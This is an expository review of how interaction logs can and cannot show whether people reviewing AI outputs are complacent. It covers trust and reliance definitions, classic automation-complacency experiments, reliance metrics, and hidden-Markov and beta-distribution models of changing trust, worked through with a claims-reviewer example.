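# Inferring human complacency toward AI from interaction logs

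## Reliance, trust, complacency and what a log records

Software that offers people AI-written text, code or decisions usually keeps an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what each person did with each output, including whether they accepted, edited or rejected it, opened a source, or waited. Collecting these records doesn't require an experiment. They also bear on whether people who supervise an automated system still check it, a question human-factors researchers have asked about pilots since at least the early 1980s. Researchers use the term "complacency" for checking too little. Whether anyone can infer complacency from a log depends on what the log contains and how much checking counts as enough.

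Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft claims decisions, and a human reviewer must approve or reject each draft before it goes out. One day the reviewer approves 98 of 100 drafts. The acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs a person accepts for whatever reason, is 98%. A manager who sees this figure asks whether the reviewer is still checking the drafts.

Several explanations are consistent with a reviewer approving 98 of 100 drafts. The AI may have been right 98 times, and the reviewer caught the two mistakes. The reviewer may have read each file and reached a conclusion before seeing that the draft agreed, so that the AI only saved some typing. The reviewer may have stopped reading at around the tenth draft. If approval takes one click but rejection takes a written justification and a second signature, the reviewer may also have approved drafts they doubted when the sums were small.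 Each explanation can be true of different files on the same day, and the acceptance rate does not distinguish them. The reviewer approves 98 drafts if two are wrong and they catch both, but also if ten are wrong and they catch only two, in which case eight claimants get a wrong decision.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a state of mind and a log contains only behaviour, so the manager can only infer from the log that the reviewer trusts the AI too much. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), whose definitions writers on AI still use, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour in which the AI's output determines or changes what the person does. Lee and See connect the two with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which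 beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude inclines the person towards an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often keep operators from using a system they trust and mean to use. They may lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, independently of trust. This is why Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add the reverse case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it. The reviewer with the tedious rejection form is close to that position. How far trust and reliance diverge has to be measured, but their definitions give no reason to treat one as a proxy for the other.

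Neither of them is a fault. Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which can lead to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be about right on average and still cause problems. If the claims AI handles broken windows well and disputed injuries badly, a reviewer who trusts it equally on both will approve injury claims that needed a second look. Lee and See call this low functional specificity, and a single acceptance rate for the whole day would not reveal it.

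### Overreliance, automation bias and complacency

Overreliance, like reliance, is behaviour. It means relying on an AI output that is wrong, or relying on an AI more than its quality warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who defers to an AI and accepts code with a security vulnerability, despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

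Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the aid gave no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that it occurs in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

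Complacency is checking an AI's outputs less than the risk and the effort of checking warrant. An older definition from aviation also depends on what is justified. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites the coding manual of NASA's incident-reporting system, which describes a self-satisfaction that may end in non-vigilance because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A reviewer who reads one draft in twenty closely may be checking too little, about enough or too much. Judging which requires a standard of adequate checking, based on how often the AI errs, how much harm an error does and how much effort a check takes. Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both, and report that simple practice does not remove complacency.

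Overreliance and complacency can occur separately. A reviewer who reads a draft carefully but misses a subtle error has relied on a wrong output without being complacent. If a reviewer approves a hundred drafts without reading them and all hundred happen to be right, the reviewer has approved no errors but may well be complacent. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities. But to count cases among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, they had language models look for people relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", which is closer to complacency.

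### The 1993 monitoring experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic laboratory demonstration. It reports two experiments with 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues details what is evidently the main experiment, with 24 adults. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, while an automated routine monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge drifted from its centre. The routine usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it in four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks. They also said that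 the routine was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for catching its misses.

For one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore faced the same average number of failures per participant.

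In the first block, the two groups did not differ reliably in how many failures they detected. In all eleven later blocks, the variable-reliability group did better. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When the researchers shut the automated routine off for the final 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. In the other experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

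The comparison between the groups is some evidence that poor detection here reflected complacency and not just a heavy workload. Participants in the variable group watched the gauges better and did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so closer monitoring did not measurably harm their other tasks. Both groups had also detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand. The level of constant reliability made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers too. People whose routine missed seven faults in sixteen were not reliably more watchful than people whose routine missed two, though a routine that misses seven in sixteen needs watching by almost any standard. The subgroups were small, so this is only weak evidence that the level doesn't matter. Both levels were also far below 99%, and the researchers thought complacency could still limit performance at or above that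 figure, a range they did not test.

A questionnaire would have been a poor substitute for the gauges. Lee and See cite a related study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, contrary to what the scale's name suggests, people who scored high on a scale of "complacency potential" detected more failures under constant reliability than the others did (53.4% against 18.7%).

The result was possible because the researchers had scripted every failure and knew exactly when a keypress was due. In a block with 87.5% reliability, fourteen of the sixteen faults required no action, so the records of a participant who watched every gauge and one who watched none could differ only on the other two.

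### What a log holds

A workplace has no such script. What it has instead is some subset of the following fields.

| Field | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | The draft, suggestion or proposed action | Whether it was correct, and whether the person looked at it |
| Action | Accept, edit, reject or nothing | The reason, and sometimes whether a person acted at all |
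| Time | When the output appeared and when the action followed | Whether the person spent the interval reading |
| Edits | Differences between the AI's version and the final one | Whether an edit repaired an error or only the wording |
| Sources opened | Clicks on citations, files or records | Whether the person read them, or checked somewhere else |
| Later correction | A reversal, an appeal, a bug fix | Every error that nobody discovered |

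Even a detailed log can be misread. Organisations can export activity data from Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands, to track usage and costs. Anthropic's monitoring guide lists fields that include a decision, either "accept" or "reject", and the source of that decision. The source may be the user, a configuration setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically), so an "accept" need not mean that a person looked at anything. The same record includes a duration in milliseconds, which is the time the tool took to execute, not the time a person spent deciding.

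Logs may also omit content. According to Spencer Niemi's guide on the website of the software company Elastic, every Claude Code event identifies the user and session, but the telemetry redacts prompts and tool arguments by default. An employer using the default settings would know who approved an action but not enough about the action to judge whether approving it was sensible. Other products supply totals. GitHub's *Closing down notice of legacy Copilot metrics APIs* (2026) directs customers of its coding assistant to newer metrics that include suggested and accepted lines of code, with usage data down to the individual user. Dividing accepted lines by suggested lines gives an acceptance rate, but it doesn't show how users decided what to accept.

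In an editor that suggests code as the programmer types, accepting and rejecting are explicit actions, and "ignored" can cover everything else. The programmer may have read the suggestion and decided against it, typed past it, or never seen it because a newer one replaced it. "Ignored" can also cover silent acceptance, as when a programmer reads a suggestion, likes the idea and writes it out by hand. Similarly, a doctor may dismiss an alert about a dose and then lower the dose. The log shows no acceptance in either case, but the AI's output changed what the person did, which is reliance by definition.

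Three things missing from logs matter more than any ambiguous field. A log of ordinary work seldom contains the person's own prior answer, because the AI's draft is usually on the screen before the person has formed a view. The log also doesn't record attention directly, so forty seconds on an open page may have been spent reading or on a telephone call. And it often doesn't show whether the decision was correct. An insurer, for example, learns that a claim was wrongly decided if the claimant appeals, but a claimant who was wrongly paid has no reason to appeal.

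### Influence, appropriateness and catching errors

The manager's question could be a request for any of several quantities, and they need different data.

One is influence, or how far the AI changes what the person decides. To measure it, an analyst needs some estimate of what the person would have decided alone. Counting acceptances won't do, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, because it lumps together people who relied on the AI and people who already agreed with it. Experimenters therefore often ask for an answer before they show the AI's. They can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, or for numerical judgments the weight of advice:

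weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A reviewer who values a claim at £1,000, sees the AI's figure of £2,000 and settles on £1,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight alone doesn't show whether this reliance was good or bad, because an AI that talks a reviewer out of a mistake also has influence.

Whether the influence is appropriate depends on who was right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured this objectively, excluding work that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants decided in more than one step, which people seldom do in ordinary work. Twenty of the studies used novices. Raees and Papangelis also warn against judging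 reliance by results, because a person who accepts everything from a very accurate AI will score well without telling correct advice from incorrect. Open-ended work, such as drafting or personal advice, may have no agreed correct answer to score against.

The remaining quantity is the probability that the person would notice if the AI were wrong. This is closest to what the manager wants to know, but ordinary records provide the least evidence about it, since a day of correct drafts contains no errors to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues list interaction logs and transcripts as the data source for tracking adoption over a session, and controlled studies with planted errors as the source for comparing reliance with actual correctness and for observing verification. For the insurer, that would mean adding known mistakes, or seeded errors, to the drafts. A reviewer who caught both of two wrong drafts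 has a catch rate of 100%, and one who caught two of ten has a catch rate of 20%, but their logs can be the same until someone establishes which drafts were wrong.

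## Why accepting an AI suggestion does not by itself show reliance

When a reviewer approves an AI's draft, the log entry is the same whether the draft changed the reviewer's decision or the reviewer would have made the same decision without it. The log can't distinguish these cases because it only records what the reviewer did after receiving the draft.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict exactly the same data, so more data can't show which is correct. With a million approvals, we could estimate the acceptance rate almost perfectly and still be as uncertain about the AI's influence as before. A more accurate AI doesn't solve the problem either. A competent reviewer and an accurate AI agree on most files because both are right, so the acceptance rate can be very high even when the AI hardly influences the reviewer.

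Approving a wrong draft is also ambiguous, because when the only options are to pay or refuse, a reviewer who misjudges a file independently gives the same wrong answer as a mistaken AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone into an error or the person could not have solved the case alone.

### Recording an answer before showing the AI's

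Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, distinguish two designs. In the sequential design, people answer before they see the AI's advice, while in the concurrent design, the task and the advice appear together. The sequential design comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. They also had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, which gave the experimenters some assurance that participants had read the advice.

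Most products are concurrent, since asking people to answer first takes up time the AI was supposed to save. The two designs may also produce different behaviour. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, cite one study in which answering first improved accuracy, presumably by making people think for themselves, and two that found no difference in overall performance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, suggest that people may anchor on their first answer. If they do, a sequential experiment will understate how often the same people defer when they see the AI's answer from the start. Similar overall performance doesn't rule this out, because someone about as accurate as the AI can defer to it often or rarely and get much the same score.

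Steyvers and Kumar also describe two compromises. In one, the person must request the AI's advice, and in the other, the advice appears after a delay. A request shows that the person wanted help with that file, and a delay gives them time to form a view, but neither records what they thought before seeing the advice.

### What a first answer makes measurable

The switch fraction covers only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from cases of initial agreement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into their formal definition:

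reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

How often a person relies on an AI is separate from how well they choose when to rely on it. Two people may each follow the AI in half of their disagreements with it, one mostly when the AI is right and the other at random.

The weight of advice, the equivalent for numerical estimates, is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's and erratic when the two are close. If a reviewer estimates £1,000, sees the AI's £1,010 and settles on £1,030, the weight is 3, which is weak evidence of how much the AI influenced the reviewer.

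Schemmer and colleagues proposed two further measures that account for whether the person or the AI was right. In a sequential task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They discard the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, and sort the rest by whether the person was right to switch or stay. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer.

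| Measure | Calculation | Needs a first answer | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Outputs accepted ÷ outputs shown | No | No |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | Yes | No |
| Weight of advice | Movement from the first estimate ÷ distance to the AI's estimate | Yes | No |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | Yes | Yes |
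| Relative self-reliance | First answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | Yes | Yes |

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifier advising them was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Among participants who received no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

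That reading is doubtful. People kept a correct answer 72% of the time, so they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, and they switched to correct advice only 30% of the time. They seldom switched, and whether the advice was right made almost no difference. Their accuracy fell from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it. A second group, which also saw which words had influenced the classifier, switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they distinguished between the two at least somewhat.

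The two measures therefore have to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The first result alone would make the examples look like an improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem. Explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a reliable difference. When most advice is right, people can raise this kind of score just by following more of it.

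These measures need a lot of data when the AI is accurate. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 files, and a reviewer working alone would be right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is right, only about eight files count towards the reviewer's relative self-reliance.

### Estimating the first answer nobody recorded

Tejeda and colleagues wanted to measure switching in the concurrent design, where there is no first answer. Their method needs some trials without the AI, which they use to estimate how each person would have done alone on the assisted trials. They attribute agreement with the AI beyond that level to its influence.

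They begin with an item-response model, the kind of model that examiners use to separate a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. Unaided accuracy θ is the probability that a given person gets a given item right alone:

log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and s is how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones. If enough people answer the same items without help, and the analyst knows the correct answers, the model gives a θ even for an item that a particular person saw only with the AI's advice.

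The next part describes what happens when advice appears. Tejeda and colleagues assume that the person privately reaches an answer and keeps it if the AI agrees. If the AI disagrees, the person adopts its answer with the switching probability α. For a decision with two options, this gives:

P(accept | AI right) = θ + (1 − θ)α

P(accept | AI wrong) = (1 − θ) + θα

In the first equation, the person either would have been right anyway or would have been wrong but switches to the AI's answer. In the second, the person either makes the AI's mistake independently or gives up a correct answer. Once we know θ from the unaided trials, α is the only unknown.

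People are less likely to make the same mistake as the AI by chance when there are more than two options. The model spreads a person's errors evenly over the wrong options, so someone with a θ of 0.80 would independently choose the AI's wrong answer 20% of the time with two options, but only 1.3% of the time with 16. Accepting the AI's wrong answer is therefore much stronger evidence of reliance when there are 16 options. But the even spread is a simplification. If people and the AI both tend to mistake blurred cats for dogs, the model will count some of their shared mistakes as switching.

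Tejeda and colleagues also let α vary with the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and the classifier. They estimated it with a hierarchical model, which stabilizes each person's estimate using the pattern across the group.

In the concurrent experiment, 60 people each classified 256 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as chair, bear and airplane. They had the AI's advice on 192 photographs and worked without it on the other 64. The researchers used three classifiers, one less accurate than people on average, one about equal and one more accurate, and assigned 20 participants to each. Participants were not told how accurate their classifier was, but they saw the correct answer after every trial. Another 75 people did a sequential version with 192 photographs each, which let the researchers observe their switching directly.

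The switching that the model inferred in the first, concurrent experiment resembled the switching that the researchers observed in the second, sequential one. In both, people took advice more often when they were unsure, when the classifier was confident and when it was more accurate. Final accuracy was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% for the three classifiers in the first experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the second.

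This is good evidence that the method can recover how a group behaves, but weaker evidence about any one person. Different people did the two experiments, so nobody's inferred α could be compared with their own observed switching. The match was also qualitative, with some differences in the numbers. Part of it was built in, because the fitting procedure forced switching to move in one direction as people's confidence changed. The procedure placed no such constraint on the effects of the AI's confidence or accuracy, so the match on those is more informative. When Tejeda and colleagues predicted trials they had held back, the model somewhat underestimated how much the AI's help improved accuracy.

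Two features of the model limit what it can show about complacency. It does not describe how a person's reliance develops over a session, although the participants in the 1993 monitoring experiment fell behind only after some time with the automation. It also assumes that everyone forms their own answer. A reviewer who approves drafts unread has not formed one, but has the same α of 1 as a reviewer who studies every file and then always defers to the AI. The parameter measures the AI's influence, not how much the reviewer checked beforehand.

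A workplace would also struggle to supply the data. In the experiment, a median of 15 people classified each image without help, while an insurer normally has only one reviewer per claim.

### Two reviewers who both accept 87%

Two reviewers can have nearly the same acceptance rate even if one switches to the AI's answer far more often after disagreeing with the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of files, each decision has two options, and each reviewer handles 1,000 files. Reviewer A would be right 80% of the time without the AI and switches in half of all disagreements. Reviewer B would be right 95% of the time without the AI and switches in about 7% of disagreements. For simplicity, θ and α are the same on every file.

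| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (θ) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Switching probability (α) | 0.50 | about 0.07 |
| Correct drafts accepted, out of 900 | 810 | 858 |
| Wrong drafts accepted, out of 100 | 60 | 12 |
| All drafts accepted | 870 | 870 |
| Acceptances due to switching | 130 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 850 | 946 |

A and B both accept 87% of drafts, but A accepts 60% of the wrong drafts and B about 12%. The AI changed A's answer on 130 files and B's on ten. A wrongly approved 60 drafts but would have made 20 of those mistakes without the AI, so those 20 approvals don't show reliance.

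Many other pairs of values give the same 87%. At one extreme, a reviewer who can only guess (θ = 0.50) and switches in 74% of disagreements accepts 87% of the wrong drafts and 87% of the right ones. At the other, a reviewer with a θ of about 0.96 who never switches accepts fewer than 4% of the wrong drafts. A manager who knows only that the AI is 90% accurate and that the reviewer accepts 87% of its drafts can't tell these two reviewers apart.

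A's switching doesn't show that A is complacent. A is less accurate than the AI, and switching raised A's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If accuracy were all that mattered, A should switch more often. B was slightly more accurate alone (95%) than with the AI (94.6%).

### Data that separate them

The insurer could use unaided trials to tell the reviewers apart, withholding the AI's draft on a random selection of files and having someone establish the correct decisions. On 64 such files, the number each participant saw in Tejeda and colleagues' study, A would get about 51 right and B about 61. The selection has to be random because reviewers who chose their own unaided files might pick the easy ones.

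This would usually show that B is the better judge, but it would give only a rough estimate of B's α, because 64 files are too few to estimate B's unaided accuracy, θ, to within a percentage point. With the same 87% acceptance rate, α would be 0.12 if the insurer put θ at 0.94 instead of 0.95, and 0.015 if it put θ at 0.96.

The insurer could measure α more directly by having A and B decide some files before seeing the draft, then counting how often they switch when the draft disagrees with them. This doesn't require knowing who was right. A would switch in about half of the disagreements and B in about one in fourteen, provided that answering first didn't change how they treated the advice.

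Knowing which drafts were wrong also breaks the tie, whether the errors come from an audit or from deliberate planting. Totals can be enough. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when there are two options, the AI's accuracy, the acceptance rate and the accuracy of the final decisions together determine how many right and wrong outputs a person accepted. Without the last of these, the range is wide. If the AI is 70% accurate and a person accepts 70% of its outputs, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Their equations give:

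correct outputs accepted = (AI accuracy + acceptance rate + final accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

Reviewer A accepted correct drafts in (90 + 87 + 85 − 100) ÷ 2, or 81%, of all files. The remaining six percentage points of A's 87% acceptance rate are wrong drafts. Wrong drafts make up 10% of all files, so A accepted 60% of them, the figure given in the example.

Analysts can then apply signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells right outputs from wrong ones (sensitivity, or d′) from how readily they accept or reject outputs overall (the criterion, c). Here d′ would be about 1.0 for A and 2.9 for B. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses both measures to compare designs for AI advice and reports a bias that conventional metrics did not reveal.

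Under the example's assumptions, known errors even reveal α without any unaided trials or prior answers. Adding the two acceptance equations makes θ cancel out:

α = P(accept | AI right) + P(accept | AI wrong) − 1

For A, this gives 0.90 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.50. But θ cancels only if the person is equally accurate on the files the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and files that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. In Tejeda and colleagues' data, people tended to be less confident on the images where the classifiers were less confident. Suppose a reviewer never defers, and working alone would be right on 98% of the files the AI gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong. This reviewer accepts 98% of the correct drafts and 40% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives an α of 0.38 when the true value is zero. To avoid this error, the insurer would need to know how accurate reviewers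 are without help on the files the AI gets wrong.

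## Estimating a hidden trust state from a sequence of decisions

Two claims reviewers can each reject 13 of 100 drafts in a day but in different patterns. One spreads the rejections throughout the day, while the other rejects 13 of the first 40 drafts and approves the remaining 60. The measures described so far use only totals, so they don't distinguish between the two reviewers, who both have an acceptance rate of 87%. But the order of the second reviewer's decisions suggests that something changed at about the fortieth draft. The drafts may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them.

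Researchers have built statistical models that use the order of a person's decisions. These models assume the person is in a latent state, a condition such as high or low trust that nobody can observe directly. The analyst estimates how probable each state is from the person's actions.

### Updating after each decision

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose for now that a reviewer is either attentive or complacent all day, and that the manager starts with a 20% chance that this reviewer is complacent. Suppose also that attentive reviewers accept 80% of drafts and complacent ones accept 98%. After each action, the manager updates the odds:

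new odds of complacent = old odds × P(action | complacent) ÷ P(action | attentive)

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or 1.225, so ten acceptances in a row multiply them by about 7.6, to 1.9, which is a probability of about 66%. If the reviewer then rejects a draft, the manager multiplies the odds by 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or one tenth, and the probability drops to about 16%, below the initial 20%.

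A single rejection outweighs ten acceptances whether or not the rejected draft was wrong, so a reviewer who rejects one draft at random without reading any of them looks as attentive as one who found a real error.

If the AI improves and attentive reviewers accept 95% of drafts because fewer need rejecting, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the reviewer is complacent by only 1.03.

| Probability that the reviewer is complacent | Attentive reviewers accept 80% | Attentive reviewers accept 95% |
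|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After ten acceptances | 66% | 25% |
| After one further rejection | 16% | 12% |

With the better AI, the manager would need about 65 acceptances in a row to reach 66%. As AI improves, careful and careless people increasingly do the same thing, so acceptance logs contain less information about attention.

The example assumes the percentages are known. In practice, the manager could get them by studying people whose attentiveness is known from another source, or could try to estimate them from the logs, as most of the models below do.

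### Letting the state change

A hidden Markov model drops the assumption that a reviewer stays the same all day. It has three sets of probabilities. The initial probabilities give the chance that the reviewer starts in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to each other state between decisions. The emission probabilities give the chance of each action in each state, like the 80% and 98% above. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one.

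Suppose an attentive reviewer has a 5% chance of becoming complacent before the next draft, and a complacent one has a 10% chance of becoming attentive. After the rejection in the first example, the probability of complacency was 16%. Before the next draft appears, it rises to 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.84 × 0.05, or about 19%. When the reviewer acts on that draft, the manager updates the probability as before. Because people can change state, an acceptance from early morning gradually becomes weaker evidence of the reviewer's state by the afternoon.

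An analyst who has only logs knows neither the probabilities nor the states. Expectation-maximization is a standard way to estimate both. It starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to calculate how likely each person was to be in each state at each decision. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each state, weighting each decision by how likely the person was to be in that state. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving. The result can depend on the starting guess, so analysts often try several.

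The procedure returns numbered states. Nothing in it refers to trust or complacency, and exchanging the numbers would leave the fit unchanged.

Once the analyst has the probabilities, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of states behind one person's actions. Three possible states and 20 decisions give about 3.5 billion sequences, but the algorithm avoids trying them all by keeping only the most likely sequence leading to each state at each decision. It returns only one sequence even when another is almost as likely, which matters if an employer uses the result to label someone.

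### Three states in an income-guessing task

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted a hidden Markov model to people who made a series of two-option decisions with AI advice. Earlier models had often treated accepting advice as a calculation of costs and benefits. Li and colleagues instead drew on Lee and See and other psychological work, which treats reliance partly as an expression of trust that shifts with experience. Their model has three parts:

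P(first state | person's background, first task)

P(next state | current state, next task, feedback on the last decision)

P(accept | current state, current task, feedback on the last decision)

The feedback has four possible values, because the person either accepted or rejected the last recommendation and the recommendation was either right or wrong.

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed seven features, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. After five practice profiles without the AI, each worker judged 20 more from a pool of 500, this time with the AI's prediction shown. The researchers chose these 20 so that the AI was right on 15 and wrong on five.

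Workers earned ten points for a correct decision and lost either five or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. They learned immediately whether they had been right. Forty points were worth ten cents, so a mistake in the high-penalty group cost five cents. The final data covered 4,900 decisions by 245 people who passed an attention check, 118 of them in the high-penalty group. Li and colleagues tried models with two to six states and chose the three-state model, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

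Li and colleagues count every acceptance of the AI's recommendation as reliance, although participants didn't give their own answer first. The inputs they list for their model include the profile's features but not which answer the AI recommended, so the model can't fully separate a person who defers to the AI from one who happens to share its view.

### How well the model predicted decisions

Li and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model to the decisions of four fifths of the participants and used it to predict those of the rest. They compared it with five alternatives. Three were general-purpose prediction methods: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a recurrent neural network. In the fourth, people weigh the AI's record so far against the rewards and penalties. The fifth also has a hidden level of trust, but a fixed formula determines how it rises and falls.

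The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than all five alternatives. Its predictions were also the closest to how often people accepted advice after each of the four kinds of feedback. The fixed-formula model sometimes predicted the group's acceptance rate equally well, but it was significantly worse at predicting individual decisions.

These results are good evidence that a person's next decision depends on more than the current task and the last result. Logistic regression and the decision trees used only those inputs and the person's background, so a model could beat them by keeping any useful summary of earlier decisions. A recurrent neural network can also keep such a summary, but 4,900 decisions is a small dataset for training one.

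The researchers then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Predictions became significantly worse when they removed the feedback from either the transitions between states or the acceptance decision. Removing the task information worsened predictions less, and removing it from the acceptance decision alone made no significant difference. Li and colleagues conclude that feedback affects acceptance both directly and through trust, while the task and the stakes act mainly through trust. They also found that when the penalty was high, the probability of staying in the same state rose by between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the state.

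### Other models of changing trust

Some models treat trust as a continuous value instead of a few separate levels. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot on a scale from 0 to 1. The model treats the robot's recent performance as a cause of trust, so good performance should raise the estimate. It also uses the supervisor's interventions and reports as evidence of trust, so taking over the controls should lower the estimate.

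Xu's data came from 21 robotics researchers, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, coastlines and other boundaries, and could take over the steering at any time. Every five to ten seconds, the gamepad prompted them to press a button for trust gained, lost or unchanged, and after each one-minute session they rated their trust. Xu fitted a separate model to each person because ratings varied greatly from person to person. An employer doing the same would need repeated trust reports from every employee. The button presses were also unreliable, since several participants recalled pressing "gained" or "lost" by accident.

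Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler rule based on the beta distribution, a family of probability distributions over the range from 0 to 1:

estimated trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success by the robot adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds another fixed amount to b. Suppose a is 80 and b is 20, so estimated trust is 0.80. If a success adds 20 to a, trust rises to 0.83. If a failure instead adds 50 to b, trust falls to 0.53. The rule reproduces three findings from earlier research: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. Guo and Yang estimate the starting values and the two amounts for each person from that person's trust reports, guided by data from earlier users.

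Guo and Yang tested the rule on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones. With a trust report after each of ten training trials and then one every ten trials, the rule's typical error in predicting stated trust was 0.072. A version of OPTIMo had an error of 0.139, but they had removed its information about interventions so that all the models used the same inputs.

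The main problem for the insurer is that the beta rule does not use the person's behavior. Two reviewers with the same starting values and the same AI would get the same estimates between reports, even if one read every draft and the other read none. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) extends this family of models by updating trust at every timestep within a task, using a continuous measure of how well the task is going.

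More frequent updates help only if people's beliefs change that smoothly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI was right and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the report didn't change. Across the trials they analysed, people appeared to update about half as much as a Bayesian benchmark (a slope of 0.494), but when reports did change, they changed nearly as much as the benchmark (a slope of 0.949). A model that shifts trust a little after every success could therefore fit the average while getting most individual trials wrong. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged report may hide a small change in belief, because people round their answers or don't bother to move the slider.

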